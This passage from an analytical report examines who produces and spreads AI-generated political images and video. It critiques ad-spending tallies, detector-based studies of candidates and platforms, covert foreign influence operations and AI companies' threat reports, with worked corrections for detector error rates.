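The project identified less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the whole 2024 cycle. Some of the growth in the count during 2026 came from coders working through a backlog, since they had only just started in May. But 20 of the first 33 ads had premiered since the beginning of April, so campaigns were also making more of them. The researchers regard every total as an undercount because they can't recognise undisclosed AI backgrounds or voices that look or sound normal.

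*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the total after the election. Deck credits the figure to Tuquero, writing for Poynter, and adds that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. That percentage probably refers to spending. For the Republican share of ads to rise from 81% of 220 to 90%, sponsors would have had to release almost 200 more AI ads in the last three weeks, all of them Republican. The Republican share of spending was already 88% in October, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026), so a rise to 90% would be small.

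These sums are large but make up a small part of American political ad spending. The total for the cycle passed $7 billion in late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (2026), so the AI ads that the project could identify accounted for 2% or 3% of it.

Some of the drop in disclaimers from 48% to 27% probably comes from the search method rather than growing secrecy. A search for disclaimers can only find labelled ads, and in May the researchers relied heavily on that search and on news reports. As the coders worked through more footage, they could add unlabelled ads too. Based on the rounded percentages, only about eight or nine of the 56 ads added between September and October had a disclaimer. Unlabelled ads are still harder to find, so the true share with a disclaimer is probably below 27%. The Wesleyan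 Media Project reported that unlabelled ads made up 69% of the ads in September but 78% of the spending.

The gap between the parties is too wide for overall spending to explain. In the two weeks to 11 October, ads for Republican Senate candidates cost $267 million and ads for Democrats $196 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Republicans accounted for 58% of the two-party total, well short of 88%. The project's use of news reports could exaggerate the gap if journalists were quicker to notice Republican AI ads. But Greenwood cites some independent evidence of a real difference, a survey of political consultants in which more Republicans than Democrats reported using AI every day.

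The project's published totals combine candidates and outside groups, though separating them would better show who spreads AI imagery. A "Republican" sponsor in the table may be a super PAC rather than a candidate or party committee, so political elites themselves spent less than the $137 million on the listed ads, perhaps much less. In two weeks of May, 16 of the 25 biggest political advertisers of any kind were not candidates. The Wesleyan Media Project found that outside groups paid for 82.5% of advertising in the Texas Senate race between 8 and 27 September, while the Republican candidate, Ken Paxton, spent almost nothing.

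None of those figures is specific to AI ads, but Solender looked at AI ads in six races. In New York, Pennsylvania and Texas, the candidates' own campaigns had made some of them. In Georgia, Michigan and Kentucky's 6th congressional district, all the examples came from super PACs. Solender picked these ads because they were striking, so the even split among six races doesn't show the split among 220 ads.

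Spending figures can also understate how much AI imagery candidates use because they leave out free posts, such as the AI video of James Talarico that Paxton's campaign put on X.

### Candidates' websites, emails and X posts

Ad trackers and newsrooms mostly cover campaigns that attract attention or money. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, started instead from a list of 12,977 candidates in American elections between 2023 and 2025, for offices ranging from mayor and state legislator to governor and US senator. The researchers collected text from campaign websites and emails, and text and images from campaign accounts on X, mostly from five months before an election to one month after. They then ran everything through AI detectors that a journalist or regulator could also use.

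The sample of images is much narrower than the list of candidates. Of the 104,562 images, 104,098 came from the X accounts of 1,906 candidates, and the other 464 came from the websites of 76 candidates whose text the detector had already flagged. The team left out video because collecting and analysing it would have cost too much. This matters a good deal here because many of the most aggressive uses of AI by politicians have been videos.

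The researchers ran about 30,000 text samples through Pangram, a commercial detector, which flagged 7.6% as AI-generated. For images, they asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini whether each one was AI-generated, and it flagged 6.1%.

Two of the researchers then checked a random sample of 505 X posts with a flagged image. They found no disclosure of AI in the image, in the caption or from the platform. On the campaign websites, they found one statement that the site contained AI content, with no indication of which content.

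Campaign finance reports were not much more informative. The team matched 129 candidates who had reported spending on AI tools, mostly for contacting voters or office work. Only four had paid for tools the researchers classed as able to generate images or graphics. Campaigns can use free image generators or have a consultant make the images, and neither would show up as AI spending. The detectors also found no AI content from nearly half of the 129 candidates.

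To compare candidates, the researchers gave each campaign a score from 0 to 1, called its magnitude. The score combines the average text detector score, weighted by length, with the share of images flagged. Text and images each count in proportion to their share of the items collected. Incumbents scored on average 0.014 lower than challengers, a relative difference of about 20%. Candidates in open races, which have no incumbent, scored in between. The team found no sign that money explained the gap. Incumbents may score lower because they have more staff, more real photographs of themselves at work and less need to get noticed, but the study did not test those explanations.

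Republicans scored only 0.003 higher than Democrats, or about 5% in relative terms, a far smaller gap than the seven-to-one ratio in Wesleyan's list of ads. The two studies cover different years and different material, and either could be right about what it measured. Perhaps campaigns in both parties use AI for routine writing, while Republican sponsors are much keener to put it in attack ads.

The researchers calculated the score for 7,144 candidates but had X images for only 1,906, so for most of the others it measures only text. A challenger who wrote a policy page with a chatbot gets a high score without posting any AI images. The incumbency result is therefore decent evidence about who uses AI in a campaign, but weak evidence about who spreads AI imagery.

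The average score for US House candidates rose from 0.062 in 2024 to 0.135 in 2025, but the 2025 figure covers only 12 candidates in six special elections. The increases in state legislative races were smaller, from 0.057 to 0.076 in lower chambers and from 0.055 to 0.089 in upper chambers, but they are based on many more candidates.

The researchers also tested whether candidates used less AI in states with laws on AI in elections. They compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, and adjusted for the year, party, incumbency, funding and the partisan lean of the district. Across all offices, they found no clear difference (−0.018 on a transformed scale, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.059 to 0.023). Federal candidates under a state law used somewhat less AI (−0.035, with an interval from −0.064 to −0.005), but state and municipal candidates did not measurably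 differ.

The team warns that these comparisons don't show that the laws caused anything. The federal result looks especially fragile because the method needs states that had federal candidates both before and after a law. Few states can have had both, since 938 of the 956 congressional candidates on the study's lists ran in 2024.

The lack of an overall difference isn't strong evidence against the laws either. Most of them target deceptive media, while the score covers every kind of AI text and image, so a law could stop every deceptive deepfake in a state and barely change its candidates' average score.

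### How detector errors distort a low rate

A more basic problem with the 6.1% figure for images is that detectors flag some real images as AI-generated. When nearly all the images are real, these false alarms can outnumber the correct detections.

Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 campaign images are AI-generated, and that a detector catches two-thirds of AI images but also flags 10% of real ones. It will correctly flag 20 images and wrongly flag 97. A researcher who counted every flagged image as AI-generated would report a share of 11.7%, nearly four times the true 3%, and about five out of six flagged images would be real.

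There is a standard correction for this, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests. Let *p* be the true share of AI images, *d* the detection rate (the share of AI images that the detector flags) and *f* the false-positive rate (the share of real images that it flags). The flagged share, *q*, is the sum of the correct detections and the false alarms:

*q* = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

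Solving for the true share gives:

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

The formula requires the detector's error rates. Gueorguieva and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images from an earlier study of X posts about the 2024 election, half labelled AI-generated and half labelled real. They report that the model's answers matched the labels 78.3% of the time, with 16.5% false negatives and 5.2% false positives.

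These three percentages add up to 100%, so they must be shares of all 340 images. On that reading, the model wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 real images, a false-positive rate of about 10.4% rather than 5.2%. It also missed about 56 of the 170 AI images, so it detected about 67% of them.

Putting these rates into the formula gives (6.1 − 10.4) / (67 − 10.4), or about −8%, which is impossible for a share of images. If the detector had wrongly flagged campaign images as often as it did images in the test, it would have flagged about 10% of them even if no candidate had ever posted an AI image, but it flagged only 6.1%.

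The 5.2% and 16.5% do not fit as error rates within each half of the test, because the model would then have agreed with the labels about 89% of the time, not 78.3%. Even if they were such rates, the corrected share would be only about 1%.

The most likely explanation is that the test images differed from the campaign images. General users' posts about an election probably include more memes and heavily edited pictures, which are easy to mistake for AI, while candidates post many ordinary photographs of rallies and handshakes. The test labels may also contain errors, because the earlier study used another AI model, GPT-4o, as its detector. Some of the 18 false alarms could be AI images that GPT-4o had missed. Chance is a less convincing explanation, because with 170 real images the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate is about 7% to 16%, which is above 6.1%.

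The flagged share shows only that the false-positive rate on campaign images was at most about 6.1%, assuming the detector flags AI images more often than real ones. The table gives the corrected share for several possible false-positive rates, keeping the detection rate at 67%.

| False-positive rate on campaign images | Corrected share of AI images | Share of flagged images that are real |
|---|---|---|
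| 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| 2% | 6.3% | 31% |
| 4% | 3.3% | 63% |
| 6% | 0.2% | 98% |

The true share of AI images among those the candidates posted could be close to zero, or 9%, or higher still if the detector missed more than a third of the AI images. But the study is wrong to describe its measure for images as a lower bound on actual use, because that requires that false alarms don't outnumber the AI images the detector missed. To settle this, the researchers would need to check a few hundred of the campaign images by other means, such as tracing the originals, and calculate the detector's error rates from those.

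The same problem affects the finding on disclosure, since nobody labels a real photograph as AI. If the false-positive rate was 4%, about 185 of the 505 posts the researchers checked had an AI image, and it would still be striking that none disclosed it. If the rate was 6%, only about nine had one, and the lack of disclosure would mean very little.

Comparisons between groups are more reliable. If the detector has the same error rates on incumbents' and challengers' images, false alarms inflate both figures and largely cancel out when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference would understate the true one. But the error rates could easily differ, for example if challengers post more home-made graphics and the detector tends to mistake those for AI.

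### Everyone else's posts

Each of these counts covers only sources chosen in advance: one president's feed, the sponsors of political ads, or a list of candidates. Anonymous accounts could appear on Wesleyan's list only if they bought political ads, however many AI videos they posted for free. The counts give some idea of how often political elites post AI imagery but, like the individual cases, can't establish what share of all AI-generated political imagery comes from them.

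If every image that GPT-5.4-mini flagged on X was AI-generated, 1,906 candidates posted about 6,350 such images over three election years. The candidate data don't show how many ordinary users posted, which could be fewer than that or a thousand times as many. Estimating the elites' share requires a sample of political posts from all users, with view counts, in which each picture has the same chance of being included no matter who shared it.

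## Who shares AI political images among all users

Several research teams have collected something close to the sample needed for this comparison. They gathered posts about an election from all users of a platform, used a detector to identify AI-generated images and looked at which accounts had posted them. None of the teams reported politicians' accounts separately, so no study directly gives politicians' share of these posts. The totals still put a rough ceiling on that share, but politicians' share of the views is much harder to work out.

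### How many accounts post AI images

*Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has the largest sample, 24.7 million posts about the US presidential election from July to September 2024, containing 2.5 million images. The study used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to classify whether each image was AI-generated. The model gave a usable answer for about 90% of the images and flagged 12.33% of those, roughly 275,000, as AI-generated.

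Some of these were false alarms. Correcting for them requires the detection rate *d* and the false-positive rate *f*, but Chen and colleagues report only an F1 score of 0.96. F1 is a single number that combines how many AI images a detector catches with how often its flags are right. They tested the model on 1,200 AI images and 1,200 others, and for an evenly split test:

F1 = 2*d* / (1 + *d* + *f*)

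Many pairs of error rates give 0.96. At one extreme, the detector never flags a real image but misses about 8% of AI images. At the other, it catches every AI image but flags about 8% of real ones.

| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Corrected share of AI images | Share of flagged images that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3% | 13.4% | 0% |
| 4% | 96% | 9.1% | 30% |
| 8.3% | 100% | 4.4% | 65% |

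The true share was therefore between about 4% and 13%, if the detector did as well on election posts as in the test. It may have done worse, because the real images in the test were random pictures from the web, while election posts include many memes and screenshots.

Chen and colleagues also found that 10% of image sharers accounted for 80% of the AI images. The 10% must refer to all 379,000 accounts that shared any image. If it referred only to the roughly 88,000 accounts that shared an AI image, the other 90% of them would have shared fewer than one each. So about 38,000 accounts shared 80% of the AI images, around six each. That is a large group. For comparison, Gueorguieva and colleagues' list of American candidates had about 13,000 names.

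The candidate study allows a rough comparison of volume. Its detector flagged about 6,350 images on candidates' X accounts over three election years. Even if candidates had posted all of them in the three months that Chen and colleagues covered, those images would make up only 2.3% of the 275,000. Choosing the error rates for both detectors that make the candidates' share largest raises it to just under 10%.

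The true figure could be higher, because the candidate list leaves out party committees and official government accounts. But those accounts would have to post AI images extremely often to change the result, and Trump's Truth Social feed had only 36 AI posts in nine months. If "main channel" means the accounts that post the most AI images, politicians were not the main channel on X in 2024.

The study's profile of "superspreaders" also seems to support this. Chen and colleagues ranked accounts by h-index. An account has an h-index of 20 if 20 of its AI posts each got at least 20 retweets. Of the 128 accounts in the top 1%, 64 leaned right, 24 leaned left and 40 had no clear affiliation. About 83% paid for X Premium, which gives subscribers priority in replies and searches. Their scores on a bot-detection tool formed two clusters, one typical of human users and one that suggested automation.

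The h-index puts politicians at a disadvantage. A senator who posts one AI image and gets 50,000 retweets has an h-index of 1, the same as a user whose only AI image got a single retweet. An obscure account with 20 AI posts, each retweeted 20 times, scores 20 with 400 retweets in total. The ranking identifies persistent posters well, but it could easily miss the accounts with the largest audiences. Two of the researchers read all the superspreaders' profiles to judge their politics, so they could have noted who held office, but they reported only political leaning.

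In *The Meme Is the Message*, Chang, Chen and colleagues collected 239,526 Instagram images about the US election from April to August 2024. They picked out 139 leading accounts by number of posts, total likes or average likes. AI images made up about 8.4% of what those accounts posted, compared with 5.2% for all users.

Prominent accounts posted AI images at a higher rate, but only about seven of the 139 belonged to officeholders, candidates or campaigns, including Trump, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Brazil's President Lula. Chang and colleagues name every account, and most are news outlets, meme pages, activists and entertainers. The keyword search also picked up Vogue and a Formula One team. The researchers give no separate AI rate for the politicians, though anyone with their data could calculate one.

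Labeling errors may also explain part of the gap between 8.4% and 5.2%. Manual checks found the automated labels 85–92% accurate, so the errors could be larger than the gap. The leading accounts posted nearly three times as high a proportion of memes as other users, which may have caused more false positives.

After adjusting for followers and subject matter, Chang and colleagues found that AI images got less engagement, measured by likes and comments, than other images, though using a meme format partly offset this. The political pattern differed from the one on X. AI images were most common in posts that supported Democrats and least common in posts that supported Republicans, so the right-leaning superspreaders on X may reflect that platform's users more than a general tendency.

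### How far the images travel

The best evidence on reach comes from Canada. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 187,778 posts with images on X, Bluesky and Reddit from 24 to 29 April 2025, the week of the vote. The paper uses "deepfake" for any AI-generated image, whether or not it shows a real person. Its detector flagged 5.86% of the images overall and 7.9% of those on X as AI-generated.

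Detector errors matter much less here. The team tested the detector on hand-checked images from the same social media data, where it wrongly flagged 0.8% of real images and caught 77.9% of AI ones. Correcting for false flags and missed images raises the overall share slightly, to 6.6%.

Right-leaning accounts had a higher rate of AI images than left-leaning ones, 9.2% compared with 3.9%. On X alone, the rates were closer, at 9.7% and 6.5%. Much of the overall gap exists because more than half of the left-leaning posts came from Bluesky, where AI images were rare regardless of the user's politics.

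Livernoche and colleagues checked view counts on X six months later. AI images made up nearly 8% of the sampled posts but got only 0.5% of the views, so the average AI image got roughly a seventeenth as many views as the average non-AI image. The politically harmful ones got 0.1% of the views. Removals don't explain the gap, since 13.8% of the posts with AI images had disappeared, compared with 13.0% of the others. Realistic fabricated scenes were less common than open attacks but drew more views.

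The researchers conclude that small or fringe accounts, rather than influential figures, drive the spread of deepfakes. They base this on a plot of each account's follower count against the number of AI images it posted. The accounts that posted the most AI images mostly had modest followings, and accounts with large followings rarely posted them.

That is good evidence about posting but not about spread. Livernoche and colleagues would have to show how the 0.5% of views split between large and small accounts to support their conclusion. They classified accounts as left-leaning, right-leaning or unknown, and did not identify politicians.

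The data also exclude reposts. When a party leader reposts a stranger's AI image, X counts the resulting views on the stranger's post, so some of the reach credited to small accounts could come from politicians' reposts.

Still, AI images received only 0.5% of the views of the sampled posts on X in that election, so their reach was small no matter how much of it came from politicians.

Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, seem to have found the opposite. They studied 91,452 posts from between January 2023 and January 2025 that had a Community Note, a correction that X users write and that becomes visible once raters with different perspectives find it helpful. Based on the notes, an AI model classed 4,577 of the posts (5%) as AI-generated. These got 8% more impressions than other misleading posts, and 10% more after adjusting for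 followers and other characteristics.

According to the paper's abstract, AI-generated misinformation was more likely to come from smaller accounts. But accounts that made AI posts had more followers on average than the others, 950,660 compared with 585,671. A few very large accounts could produce that difference even if the typical account making AI posts was small, but the figures don't show that large accounts avoided making them.

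This sample covers every subject, not just politics, and about 30% of the AI posts sorted by topic were about entertainment. The labels are also noisy. When three assistants checked 400 posts, they judged about 75% of those labelled AI to be AI-generated, but also 22% of those labelled as something else. Drolsbach and Pröllochs estimated users' partisanship from the public figures they followed, but did not record whether the users were public figures themselves.

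The two studies are compatible because they cover posts with different reach. The Canadian sample includes thousands of AI images that hardly anyone saw. The posts with Community Notes averaged more than two million impressions each, since people rarely correct posts that few others have seen. Small accounts could therefore post most of the AI images while large accounts post many of the popular ones. But an account with a million followers may belong to an influencer, a news aggregator or a comedian rather than a politician.

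Based on the American figures, if candidates posted 2.3% of the AI images on X, they would need about 42 times as many views per image as everyone else to get half of all views. If they posted nearly 10%, they would need about nine times as many. In the Reuters Institute's coronavirus study, false claims from prominent people drew at least 12 times the engagement of claims from the public. If a ratio of 12 applied to AI images, candidates would get between 22% and 57% of the attention.

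That range is only an illustration. The coronavirus ratio comes from a small sample, and many of the candidates were running for state legislatures or city halls and probably had few followers. The calculation also leaves out the president. But none of the platform samples rules out the possibility that politicians get a large share of the views.

### Incidents with a known source

Some incident databases record who was responsible for each case, though they don't measure the volume of ordinary posts. The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE, 2025) collected reports of generative AI use in the 50 countries that held competitive elections in 2024. It attributed 25% of the incidents to candidates and parties, 20% to foreign actors and 9% to other sources. The remaining 46% had no known source.

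The unknown cases leave a wide range of possible answers:

| Producer | Share if it made none of the unknown cases | Share if it made all of them | Share of cases with a known source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates and parties | 25% | 71% | 46% |
| Foreign actors | 20% | 66% | 37% |
| Other | 9% | 55% | 17% |

The share that candidates and parties produced openly is probably much closer to 25% than to 71%. Using 46% as the best estimate means assuming that the unknown cases resemble the known ones, which they almost certainly don't. A party identifies itself when it publishes an AI video on its own account, but covert operations try hard to avoid being identified. The unknown cases must therefore come mostly from people who hid or whom nobody bothered to trace.

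Politicians could account for a larger share of the AI political images that are spread than of those that are produced. If nobody identified who made the fake Taylor Swift images that Trump posted, a database that records who produced an image could list them under "no known source", even though most people saw them because a presidential candidate posted them.

Even the order of the groups is uncertain. If foreign actors were behind about one in nine of the unknown cases and candidates were behind none, the two groups would be tied. Candidates and parties would account for a majority of all incidents only if they were behind more than half of the unknown ones.

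IPIE relied on media reports, which favour well-known posters. This probably explains why candidates and parties account for a quarter of its incidents, while American candidates posted at most about a tenth of the AI images on X. IPIE counted audio, text and voter targeting as well as images, and its percentages don't measure how many people saw each item. Candidates and parties were the largest group with a known identity in the database, which gives the elite view some support but isn't enough to show that they were the main source.

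### The spike of August 2024

*A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) covers 231 deepfakes about the 2024 US election: 169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips. They came from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database, fact-checkers and news alerts for the word "deepfake". Trump appears in 48% of them, Kamala Harris in 34% and Elon Musk in 16%.

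The analysis covers whom the deepfakes showed and when they appeared, but not who posted them. Walker and colleagues' database has entries for sharers, so it should be possible to sort at least some items by type of poster, though news coverage would still skew the result.

Of the 231 items, 149 appeared on six days between 14 and 20 August 2024, 50 of them on 18 August. On the other days from May to December, about one appeared every three days. Postiglione and colleagues link the spike to the Democratic National Convention and suggest that people may release deepfakes strategically before major events.

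The Democratic convention is a weak explanation for the spike in deepfakes before it. There was no comparable spike before the Republican convention in July, the debates or Election Day. In the week before the Democratic convention, the deepfakes targeted Republicans slightly more often than Democrats. The researchers report extremely small p-values, but their test treats each day as separate evidence, although a week-long burst is a single event. They also date the start of the convention to 21 August, but it opened on 19 August.

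The release of a new image tool fits the start of the spike better. On 13 August, Musk's company xAI released a version of its chatbot Grok that let paying X users generate images with few restrictions, including images of politicians. The first spike came the next day. The tool's release would explain why the deepfakes showed figures from both parties, and perhaps why so many showed Musk. It doesn't explain why the spike ended within a week, since the tool remained available.

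The way the researchers collected the deepfakes could explain both the start and the end of the burst. Journalists wrote about the new generator and published examples of its output. A database built from news stories and their links would take in dozens of images from those few days, then very few once reporters lost interest. Most likely, the tool caused a real burst of images and the collection method exaggerated it. The researchers could test this by checking how many of the 149 items came from the same few articles.

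Trump's post of the Swift images on 18 August, the day of the peak, may also have contributed, because the coverage could have led reporters to other AI images from the same weekend. But the post can't account for the 71 deepfakes on 14, 15 and 17 August.

The spike also poorly reflects what people saw. Deepfakes from the week before the convention averaged 22,809 likes, compared with 60,978 for the rest. Views peaked on 21 July, the day Joe Biden withdrew from the race, when new deepfakes averaged 79.9 million views each. Based on the study's other averages, deepfakes posted that day received at least a tenth of all views in the dataset.

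### Fact-checkers' samples in Brazil and Britain

Two Brazilian counts of AI-generated content are not broken down by who posted it, so they don't show whether politicians or trolls were more responsible. OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election* summarises a study by the fact-checking agency Lupa and the university FAAP, which found at least 40 viral AI-generated political videos and images between February and June 2026. According to Agência Brasil's *AI-created fake content in Brazil more than triples from 2024 to 2025* (2026), an earlier Lupa study found that AI-made fake content had grown by 308% in a year, a fourfold rise.

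In the British sample of 112 fact-checked items, Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that 58 misrepresented what a leading politician had done or thought, often with a cloned voice. Many of the 58 followed the same template, in which the prime minister appears to announce a new fine or a limit on personal freedom. The researchers thought the same or related people might have made several of these.

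In this sample, politicians appear mainly as targets. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that those who spread the items included political actors and their supporters, public figures, parody accounts and scammers, but they did not count how many were in each group. Their examples of political actors are accounts that seemed to support Reform UK, not accounts belonging to the party or its MPs. The public figures they name are Musk and the retired American general.

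This is only modest evidence against the elite view in Britain, because fact-checkers look for content that might mislead people and would have less reason to check a party's cartoonish attack on an opponent. Full Fact's selection also leaned towards claims on Facebook and Meta's other platforms, while the widely viewed political items in the sample tended to be on X.

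## Anonymous and foreign operations, and how images reach politicians

Anonymous operators have some of the largest measured audiences for AI-generated political media. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), an investigation by DFRLab, a research unit of the Atlantic Council think tank, describes a network of YouTube channels that comment on wars. The channels use synthetic hosts, automated narration and AI-generated visuals, and their names resemble those of news outlets. Nobody appears to have published a total close to two billion views for a politician's AI posts.

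The operators seem to have been trying to attract views rather than influence votes. The total also includes every view of every video, and much of the footage may be generic war scenes that contain no false claims about anyone. The total shows how widely anonymous AI video can spread, but it doesn't measure the effect on politics.

### Storm-1516 and the German election

Storm-1516, a Russian operation that Western officials link to military intelligence, is more clearly political. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 190 fabricated stories since August 2023. Its videos often imitate news reports, with forged documents and false witnesses, and the makers process the sound and picture with AI. In its early months, the operation used real people posing as whistleblowers.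 It later turned to AI-generated personas and deepfakes, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's biggest disinformation machine isn't RT* (2025).

The best audience figures come from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online. Its *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine's European Allies Funding its Defense* (Huet, Wolf and Maitland, 2026) counts 34 Storm-1516 claims about France and Germany between January 2025 and February 2026, which drew 274 million views on X, or about eight million per claim. The total includes forged documents and fake articles as well as AI video, and it doesn't separate views of posts by the operation's own accounts from views of posts by influencers, ordinary users or politicians who shared the claims.

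Two of the claims spread in different ways. A false story that tied Emmanuel Macron to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein appeared in 38,000 posts on X and got 20.4 million views, or about 540 per post. A false story that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, had injured an airport worker with his plane got 7.8 million views from only 1,410 posts on X and Telegram, or about 5,500 per post. The Merz story probably relied on a few accounts with large followings.

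Bloomberg found that an anonymous X account called Johnny Midnight had posted almost 60 of the operation's stories to more than 630,000 followers, probably a bigger audience than most legislators have. X banned the account after Bloomberg contacted the company, then reinstated it a week later without explanation.

Storm-1516 also makes far more AI media than any politician in the counts so far. Microsoft's threat analysts recorded more than 1,000 AI-generated videos from the operation in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia's disinformation networks*. The Financial Times found at least 75 AI posts by Trump in almost five months. Bloomberg counted far fewer Storm-1516 stories than Microsoft counted videos, which suggests that many of the videos were versions of the same few claims.

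Germany voted in February 2025, and some of Storm-1516's stories that year alleged ballot tampering. NewsGuard doesn't report their views separately, but the operation's 12 claims about France and Germany from the first half of 2025 drew 97 million views in total, so those about the election must have drawn fewer.

A second Russian campaign, Operation Overload, also known as Matryoshka, posted at least 135 items on X in the first quarter of 2025, according to ISD's *Stolen voices*. It uses AI to clone experts' voices and adds them to what look like news reports. WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that the campaign's output rose from 150 videos in 14 months to 367 in the nine months to May 2025, nearly four times as many per month. But Cybersecurity Help's *Russia-aligned operation manipulates audio and images to impersonate experts* notes that few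 real people engaged with the campaign's posts, apart from one video about American foreign aid.

Audience size may be the wrong measure of Overload's success. The campaign also emails its fakes to newsrooms and fact-checkers, and CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counts over 700 such emails since September 2024. If the aim is to waste fact-checkers' time, the campaign can succeed without any public audience.

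Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* covers Overload, Doppelgänger (a Russian operation known for cloning newspaper websites) and several other campaigns. It concludes that AI made covert operations faster and larger, but that their content was still low quality.

### The comparison with politicians and news media

These view counts don't show what share of people's political information came from covert operations. The best study of that question predates AI images. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) linked a survey of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their timelines during the 2016 election. It counted a post as an exposure if it appeared in someone's timeline, whether or not the person read it.

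In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent was exposed to about four posts a day from Russian accounts, 35 from politicians and 106 from national news media. Over the whole period, 1% of respondents accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Exposure to politicians' posts was less concentrated, with the top 1% accounting for 37%.

The daily average therefore exaggerates what a typical user saw. If exposure was just as concentrated in the last month, the other 99% of respondents saw about 1.2 Russian posts a day and 22 from politicians, a ratio of 18 to one instead of nine to one. The 90% with the least exposure would have seen a Russian post about once every 11 days.

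The top 1% of this sample is only about 15 people, so a different sample could give a figure well above or below 70%. The median is more reliable because it doesn't depend on those 15, and the median respondent saw no Russian posts in a given week of the final month. Strong Republicans saw about nine times as many Russian posts as Democrats or independents did. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes.

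Most people did not follow the Russian Internet Research Agency's accounts. By election day, 75–80% of exposures to their posts came from retweets, mainly by ordinary users rather than politicians.

The 2016 results may not apply to AI video today. Social media feeds now recommend many more posts from strangers, which should help anonymous accounts, and Storm-1516 has found accounts with large followings to spread its material. Repeating the study and recording which AI images appear in people's feeds would be far more useful than another count of total views.

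### What AI companies catch

AI developers can see what covert operators ask their models to make, and most of the operations they expose have small audiences. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably in China, that used ChatGPT to make political images. One made comic strips that blamed data centres for high electricity prices. The other made cartoons of Trump for posts about tariffs, with instructions to leave out China's leader, Xi Jinping. Most of the posts got little or no engagement.

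OpenAI (2025) also measured the audience for an AI newsreader on the "Newstop Africa" channels. The TikTok videos got between 87 and 63,300 views each, and the YouTube videos averaged about 5,100.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case that is close to an experiment on what determines reach. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed, posted by an account with more than 600,000 followers, got over 150,000 views, while the least viewed, posted by an account with 827 followers, got 57. The first account had about 725 times as many followers and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views, so follower numbers explain most of the gap. These were text posts, but a larger following would presumably help a picture in the same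 way.

OpenAI rates each operation from one to six on the scale described in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. Categories One to Three cover spread on social media. An operation reaches Four when mainstream media amplify it, Five when celebrities or political candidates do, and Six if it prompts a policy response or includes a call for violence.

The scale doesn't measure audience size. OpenAI's February 2026 report placed a campaign in Argentina at the low end of Category Four because regional news sites had published its articles, even though its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions. An operation that reached 100 million people through anonymous accounts alone could stay in Category Three. Category Five requires famous people by definition, so researchers can't use the ratings to test whether covert operations need them to succeed.

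In October 2026 OpenAI gave a Russian operation in Latin America a rating of five, its highest so far, according to Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026). The operatives ran a fake think tank and circulated fake audio, including a clip of a Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians. The rating came from a different stunt. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operatives said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. After a Polish news site covered one event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on Bandera's admirers.

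OpenAI's most successful known case reached a politician, but apparently without an AI image. The operatives mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their bosses, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of their work.

An Iranian operation in the same report placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. Like the Russian operation, it did better when it reached people through others' existing audiences. Its social media comments attracted little attention, but one outlet that published the articles had almost two million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

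### What threat reports miss

Companies can report only the operations they detect, and they don't publish everything they detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the most notable and novel cases, which it acknowledges "aren't typical misuse". Readers can't estimate from such a selection how common covert operations are.

A company may also lose sight of an operation once its model refuses to help. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for a plan to attack Japan's prime minister online, and the model refused. The campaign apparently went ahead without ChatGPT, and OpenAI learned this only because the user came back for help editing status reports.

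Such reports are doubtful evidence of impact, since operatives have reasons to impress their managers. The Russian operatives in Latin America took credit for events they hadn't caused.

Low engagement may reflect removals as well as a lack of interest. Meta took down a group of Russian-run pages aimed at African countries when the largest had about 3,000 followers, and X suspended accounts in one of the Chinese networks. Nobody knows how many followers these pages and accounts would have gained without the removals. The Johnny Midnight account, which X left up except for one week, suggests that an anonymous account can grow very large if a platform tolerates it.

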